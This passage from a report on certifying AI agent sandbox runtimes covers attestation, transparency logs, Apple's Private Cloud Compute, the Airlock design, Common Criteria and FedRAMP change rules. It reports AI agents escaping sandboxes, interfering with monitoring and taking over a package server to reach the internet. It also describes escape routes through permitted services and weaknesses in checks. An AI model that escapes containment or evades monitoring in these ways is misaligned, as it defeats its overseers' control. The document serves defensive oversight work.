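The company next records the fingerprint in a transparency log, a public list that lets outsiders detect any removed or altered entry. The log's software usually arranges entries in a tree by hashing each one, then hashing the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. Altering an old entry changes the root, so anyone who saved the earlier root can detect the change. The operator can prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular release by supplying about 20 hashes. Outsiders also need to compare roots with each other, since a dishonest operator could show different logs to different customers.

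When a machine starts, trusted hardware or firmware measures the software by computing the fingerprint of each component before it runs. It combines the fingerprints one after another:

new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next component).

The final value depends on every component and on their order. The hardware signs this value with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The signed report also includes a random number that the customer just sent, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

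Finally, the customer's software checks the signature and the random number and looks for the measured value in the log. If everything matches, it encrypts the customer's data with a key that belongs to the machine in the report. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could present a good machine's report and send the data to a different machine.

For Tarn, the assessor would also have to publish a signed list of the releases it has assessed. The log shows only that the company published a release, not that anyone checked it. It also keeps old releases forever, including those with known flaws. The assessor's list should therefore expire every day, so customers' software has to fetch a current copy before it hands over source code or access tokens.

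### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses most of this chain. It handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, and Apple promises that nobody else, including its own staff, can read the user's data. The phone encrypts each request only to servers whose measured software matches a release in Apple's public log. Apple also left out remote shells and designed the servers to refuse new code after start-up, which makes the start-up measurement a more reliable indication of what runs later.

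Apple committed to publishing every production software image within 90 days of its entry in the log, but only part of the security-critical source code. Outside researchers therefore mostly examine binaries and cannot trace all of them to source. A phone may also trust a release for up to 90 days before outsiders can inspect it. If Tarn followed the same schedule, about 12 weekly releases could pass in that time. The delay may be acceptable for a system that relies on researchers to expose a broken promise eventually, but a certificate requires the assessor to see the release before customers use it.

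In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres for its most demanding work, including tasks in which a model uses tools. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware involved. Where a compromised component could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so one manufacturer's failure should not be enough to fake a report. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer, so early users could not assume that every protection in the design was already running.

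Apple combines the technical chain with an ordinary audit. Every quarter it publishes a SOC 3 report, which is public, uses the same criteria as SOC 2 and covers a rolling 12-month period. The auditor examines how Apple prepares the servers, keeps verifying them and protects the information in them. These are human processes that a signed measurement can't cover. The auditor gives no opinion on Apple's AI services themselves.

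### Airlock

Private Cloud Compute protects users' data from the people who run the servers, but an agent runtime also has to protect outside computers from the code it runs. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to this problem. The design, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, responds to incidents such as OpenAI's, in which agents escaped sandboxes or interfered with monitoring.

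Airlock uses two confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects from the host. One runs the agent. The other, the Airlock machine, holds the real credentials, checks every network and file request against the user's policy, and records the decisions. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own, and trusted firmware prevents it from sharing memory with the host. Even if the agent takes over its machine's entire operating system, it still has to send its requests through the Airlock machine.

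The signed report covers these connections as well as the software. A customer can use it to check that only the two machines share the memory they communicate through, and that the agent's machine cannot open another such channel to the host. For certification, this is much better than a report that names only a software version, because it gives direct evidence about some of the routes out of the sandbox.

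The Airlock machine also records the fingerprint of each policy it loads, which would reveal a rule change made without a new release. It sends its records to an append-only ledger elsewhere, and a new encrypted web connection must wait until the ledger has stored a record of it. An attacker who later took over the Airlock machine could not rewrite those records, though records of some file accesses, name lookups and unencrypted web requests from the last few seconds might be missing.

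Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 agent tasks six times in each configuration. The average task took 85.7 seconds in a single virtual machine, 91.4 seconds with Airlock, and 95.0 seconds with Airlock and the ledger. Work on the machine itself took 33% longer with Airlock, but the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model. Large transfers between the two machines ran at less than half the normal speed. No commercial processor yet had the Arm security features the design needs, so the team approximated them on a low-cost development board. These experiments measured speed, and the team argued for Airlock's security by analyzing its design.

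### What a valid attestation leaves open

Trusted hardware signs a program's measurement whether or not the program is flawed. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* reported that an outside researcher using Apple's public research tools had found a serious flaw in Private Cloud Compute's published software and received $150,000. A phone that checked a server running that software would have found that it matched the log exactly. Apple's openness helped the researcher find the flaw, which is a good reason for runtime makers to publish their software too.

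The measurement also describes the software only as it was at start-up. If an agent exploits a flaw and takes control of Tarn's package service while it runs, a new report can still contain the original, correct value. Restarting the service from a clean image ends the agent's control but leaves the flaw. Abdollahi and colleagues likewise state that attestation does not prove that measured software stays uncompromised.

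Attestation also doesn't show that a policy is sensible. A firewall with a rule that permits every destination can still have a valid measurement. If operators can change the rules without restarting the firewall, the measurement may not include the rules. Tarn's company should therefore include the default settings in the measured image and report the fingerprint of each customer's allowlist separately.

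The signed report also covers only the machines that take part. If Tarn's sandbox hosts provide reports but its package service does not, customers learn nothing about the service that worried the assessor most. Airlock's guarantees do not cover misuse of remote services that the policy allows an agent to contact. An agent allowed to contact a package server like OpenAI's could therefore escape by exploiting it, although the ledger would record those connections.

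In 2025, researchers showed that attackers with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of trusted hardware from major manufacturers. Airlock does not cover physical attacks. Apple tries to limit their effect by inspecting its own servers before use and encrypting each request to only a small group of them, so one compromised server can read only a small share of requests. In Tarn's case, the company or its cloud provider physically controls the machines, so attestation would protect customers better against mistakes and remote intruders than against a determined operator.

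### Assurance continuity in the Common Criteria

Even a perfect record of which release is running doesn't tell the assessor whether a change matters. The Common Criteria deals with this through "assurance continuity", which lets a maker reuse earlier evaluation work after a change. The rules that the certifying countries share, CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), provide three procedures:

- Maintenance is for minor changes. The maker analyses their effect in an impact analysis report. If the certification body agrees that they are minor, it adds the new version to the existing certificate, usually without new work by a laboratory.
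- Re-evaluation is for major changes, such as new security requirements. A laboratory repeats the work that the changes affect and reuses the rest, and the product gets a new certificate.
- Re-assessment is for an unchanged product when attacks have improved. The laboratory updates its search for weaknesses and may attack the product again.

Countries have since moved to a newer edition. CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025) bases the Swedish procedures on version 3.1, from February 2024.

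A version added through maintenance keeps the certificate, but buyers could easily misunderstand what that means. CCDB states that maintenance does not consider attacks discovered since the original evaluation. Maintenance also does not renew the certificate. According to the *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance* from IPA, Japan's certification body, the expiry date stays the same after a successful application. Maintenance can generally continue for two years, though certification bodies may shorten or lengthen that period.

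CCDB warns against judging a change by its size, because a small edit can have far-reaching effects on assurance and a large one may have none. A bug fix can be minor or major. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one, so IPA tells makers who apply repeatedly to compare the new version with both the previous version and the one originally certified.

For a runtime, the weak point is again the boundary of the target of evaluation. Under the 2021 rules, a change to software outside the boundary is probably minor if the interface stays the same. Suppose Tarn's company had left the package service outside the boundary and then installed a version that fetched missing packages from the internet. Sandboxes would request packages as before, so the change could pass as minor even though it opened a route out of the sandbox.

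The procedure is also slow for weekly releases, because the company would have to submit 52 impact analyses a year and the certification body would have to review each one. But the distinction between a changed product and a changed attacker is useful, since a much more capable model can appear while Tarn's code stays the same.

### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, expects products to change constantly. Its newer route, FedRAMP 20x, asks companies for measurable evidence that their security works. In June 2026, FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that 20x had left its pilot and become widely available.

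FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) makes the company classify each significant change and keep a record of its reasoning:

| Type of change | FedRAMP's examples | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches, extra capacity, updated firewall rules | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | A complicated system update, a new model in an approved AI service | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
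| Transformative | A new infrastructure supplier, a move from virtual machines to containers | Give notice 30 and 10 business days beforehand, then after finishing and after checking the result |
| Change of certification class | A move to a different class of certification | Get a new assessment |

In an emergency, a company can make even a transformative change before completing the notices and assessment. Every notice must explain the change's classification, describe the effect on customers, name the person who approved the change and include the impact analysis. Companies must publish notices in machine-readable form, so a customer could automatically block an update until someone had reviewed it.

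Most of this would suit Tarn, except that FedRAMP counts regular updates to firewall rules as routine. That makes sense for a large cloud service that changes them every day, but one new rule can undermine an isolation claim by opening a route to the internet. Tarn's company should classify changes by whether they could affect a route out of the sandbox, however often it makes them.

FedRAMP still requires an independent assessment at least once a year for its three higher classes of certification. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to check that the measures in place work and match the documented ones. They must examine the measures themselves, including code where appropriate, instead of relying on documents or screenshots. For a firewall, they should confirm that the rules exist and that it blocks traffic.

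Between assessments, companies rely on automated evidence collection, in which programs read settings from live systems, compare them with the approved values and store the results. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) also call for companies to deploy a new version from a controlled record, wherever reasonable, instead of editing a live system. This would help Tarn's assessor, because a change to the firewall would appear as a new version with its own fingerprint.

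### Fresh evidence and company dashboards

Frequent checks limit how long a mistake can last. If a setting goes wrong at a random moment and the next check catches it, the mistake lasts half the interval between checks on average. The following figures assume that Tarn runs 10,000 agents a day and that the company fixes the setting immediately:

| Interval between checks | Average time until discovery | Agent runs in that time |
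|---|---|---|
| One year | About 6 months | About 1.8 million |
| Three months | About 6.5 weeks | About 460,000 |
| Seven days | 3.5 days | 35,000 |
| Three days | 1.5 days | 15,000 |
| One hour | 30 minutes | About 200 |

The middle three intervals come from the pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*. These rules required checks of machines every three or seven days and of everything else every three months. In its current guidance, FedRAMP asks companies to collect evidence continuously and detect drift, but usually sets no numbers.

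The table applies only if the check works. Running Tarn's flawed test of its default network setting every hour would have produced 8,760 green marks a year without revealing that the default was unsafe. The company also chooses what its dashboard measures, writes the checks and displays the results. Even an honest engineer may change a failing check because it seems too sensitive. A customer may well trust a page of green marks updated a minute ago more than an assessor's six-month-old report, although the report could be much better evidence.

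The pilot rules addressed part of this danger. Companies had to treat a failure in the checking process as a vulnerability, so they could not ignore a check that stopped running. Assessors had to examine whether the checks were effective, complete and protected from tampering. They could use screenshots and other static output only to evaluate the process that produced them.

Tarn's assessor could test the company's checks by opening a forbidden route on a spare host and seeing whether the dashboard turns red. It could also run its own unannounced probes from an ordinary customer account. If each weekly release had a 20% chance of being tested, independent of the others, and the probes always caught a particular open route, that route would have a 0.8^10 ≈ 11% chance of going undetected for ten releases.

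The assessor should receive the raw results at the same time as the company and count missing results as failures. This would make it harder for the company to delete a bad result, though a dishonest company could still send false data. The assessor's own probes are the best protection against false data.

Automated checks work best for claims that a control exists and is on by default. They can also repeat tests of known attacks, but showing that a runtime resists attack requires people or agents who try new ones. A dashboard should therefore show the date of the last adversarial test as prominently as the latest automated check.

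### Rules for changes to Tarn

Tarn's certificate could set out four responses to a change or a new finding:

| Response | When it applies | What the assessor does | What customers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | The release leaves every isolation component and its settings unchanged, such as a new billing page; the company adds machines that run an assessed image | Only its usual random probes | An entry in the public record of changes |
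| Partial retest | A new version of the microVM manager, guest image, firewall, name-lookup service or package service; a changed firewall rule or default; a much more capable model | Reviews the change and repeats the affected tests; for a new model, repeats the attacks from inside the sandbox | "Assessed" after the tests, with a summary of the change |
| Full reassessment | A new service that sandboxes can reach; a new outside connection for an existing service; a different class of isolation; 12 months since the last full assessment | Repeats the whole assessment, including the comparison with the documents | Notice 30 business days before a planned change; the old certificate does not cover the new design |
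| Suspension | A working escape; an unlisted release in production; a known escape flaw without a fix; a week without required evidence; a concealed change | Removes the affected releases from its list | A notice the same day, with the reason and what to do |

The company should not be the only one to classify its changes. A program can settle many cases by comparing fingerprints for every release, and the assessor can repeat the comparison. If the fingerprint of any isolation component or its settings has changed, the company can't label the release "no review".

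This works only if most releases leave the isolation components unchanged. Tarn's harness is currently an isolation component because it passes results out of the sandbox, but it also contains features that change every week. The company could move the code that passes results out into a small separate program. If 40 of the year's 52 releases then left the isolation components unchanged, the assessor would retest 12 releases instead of 52.

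For partial retests, the assessor should also compare the new release with the last fully assessed one, as IPA requires for repeated maintenance. Otherwise, ten firewall changes that each look harmless could together produce a rule set that nobody has examined as a whole.

The rules must not discourage security fixes. If the company had to wait for a retest before repairing a known flaw, customers would stay on a version that was certified but unsafe. Some sandbox products already take months to pass on fixes. The company should be able to deploy an urgent fix immediately, and the assessor should list the release as "provisional" for up to five business days while it repeats the tests. The company must also report every urgent fix. In a draft of its pilot rules, FedRAMP warned that a company that failed to track and report significant changes might have to repeat the full initial assessment.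 That penalty would be sensible here too.

Suspension needs automatic triggers because an assessor may hesitate to upset a paying client. Under the contract, a confirmed escape should suspend the certificate even if the company disputes the escape's importance. The assessor should notify customers directly, both by e-mail and in a form their software can read. Each customer can decide in advance how to respond. A bank might stop all sessions, while a hobbyist might accept a warning. By default, the customer's software should stop sending new access tokens to Tarn, and the assessor should use the notice to tell customers whether to cancel tokens they have already sent.

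In July 2026, after finding signs that agents had taken control of its package server, OpenAI replaced the server and resumed testing within days. Agents soon reached the internet again. Under Tarn's rules, the first finding would have suspended the certificate. The replacement was a new shared service with its own internet connection, so it would have needed a full reassessment before the tests resumed. The assessor might still have missed the flaw that the agents used next, but it would have had to attack the new server before certifying it.
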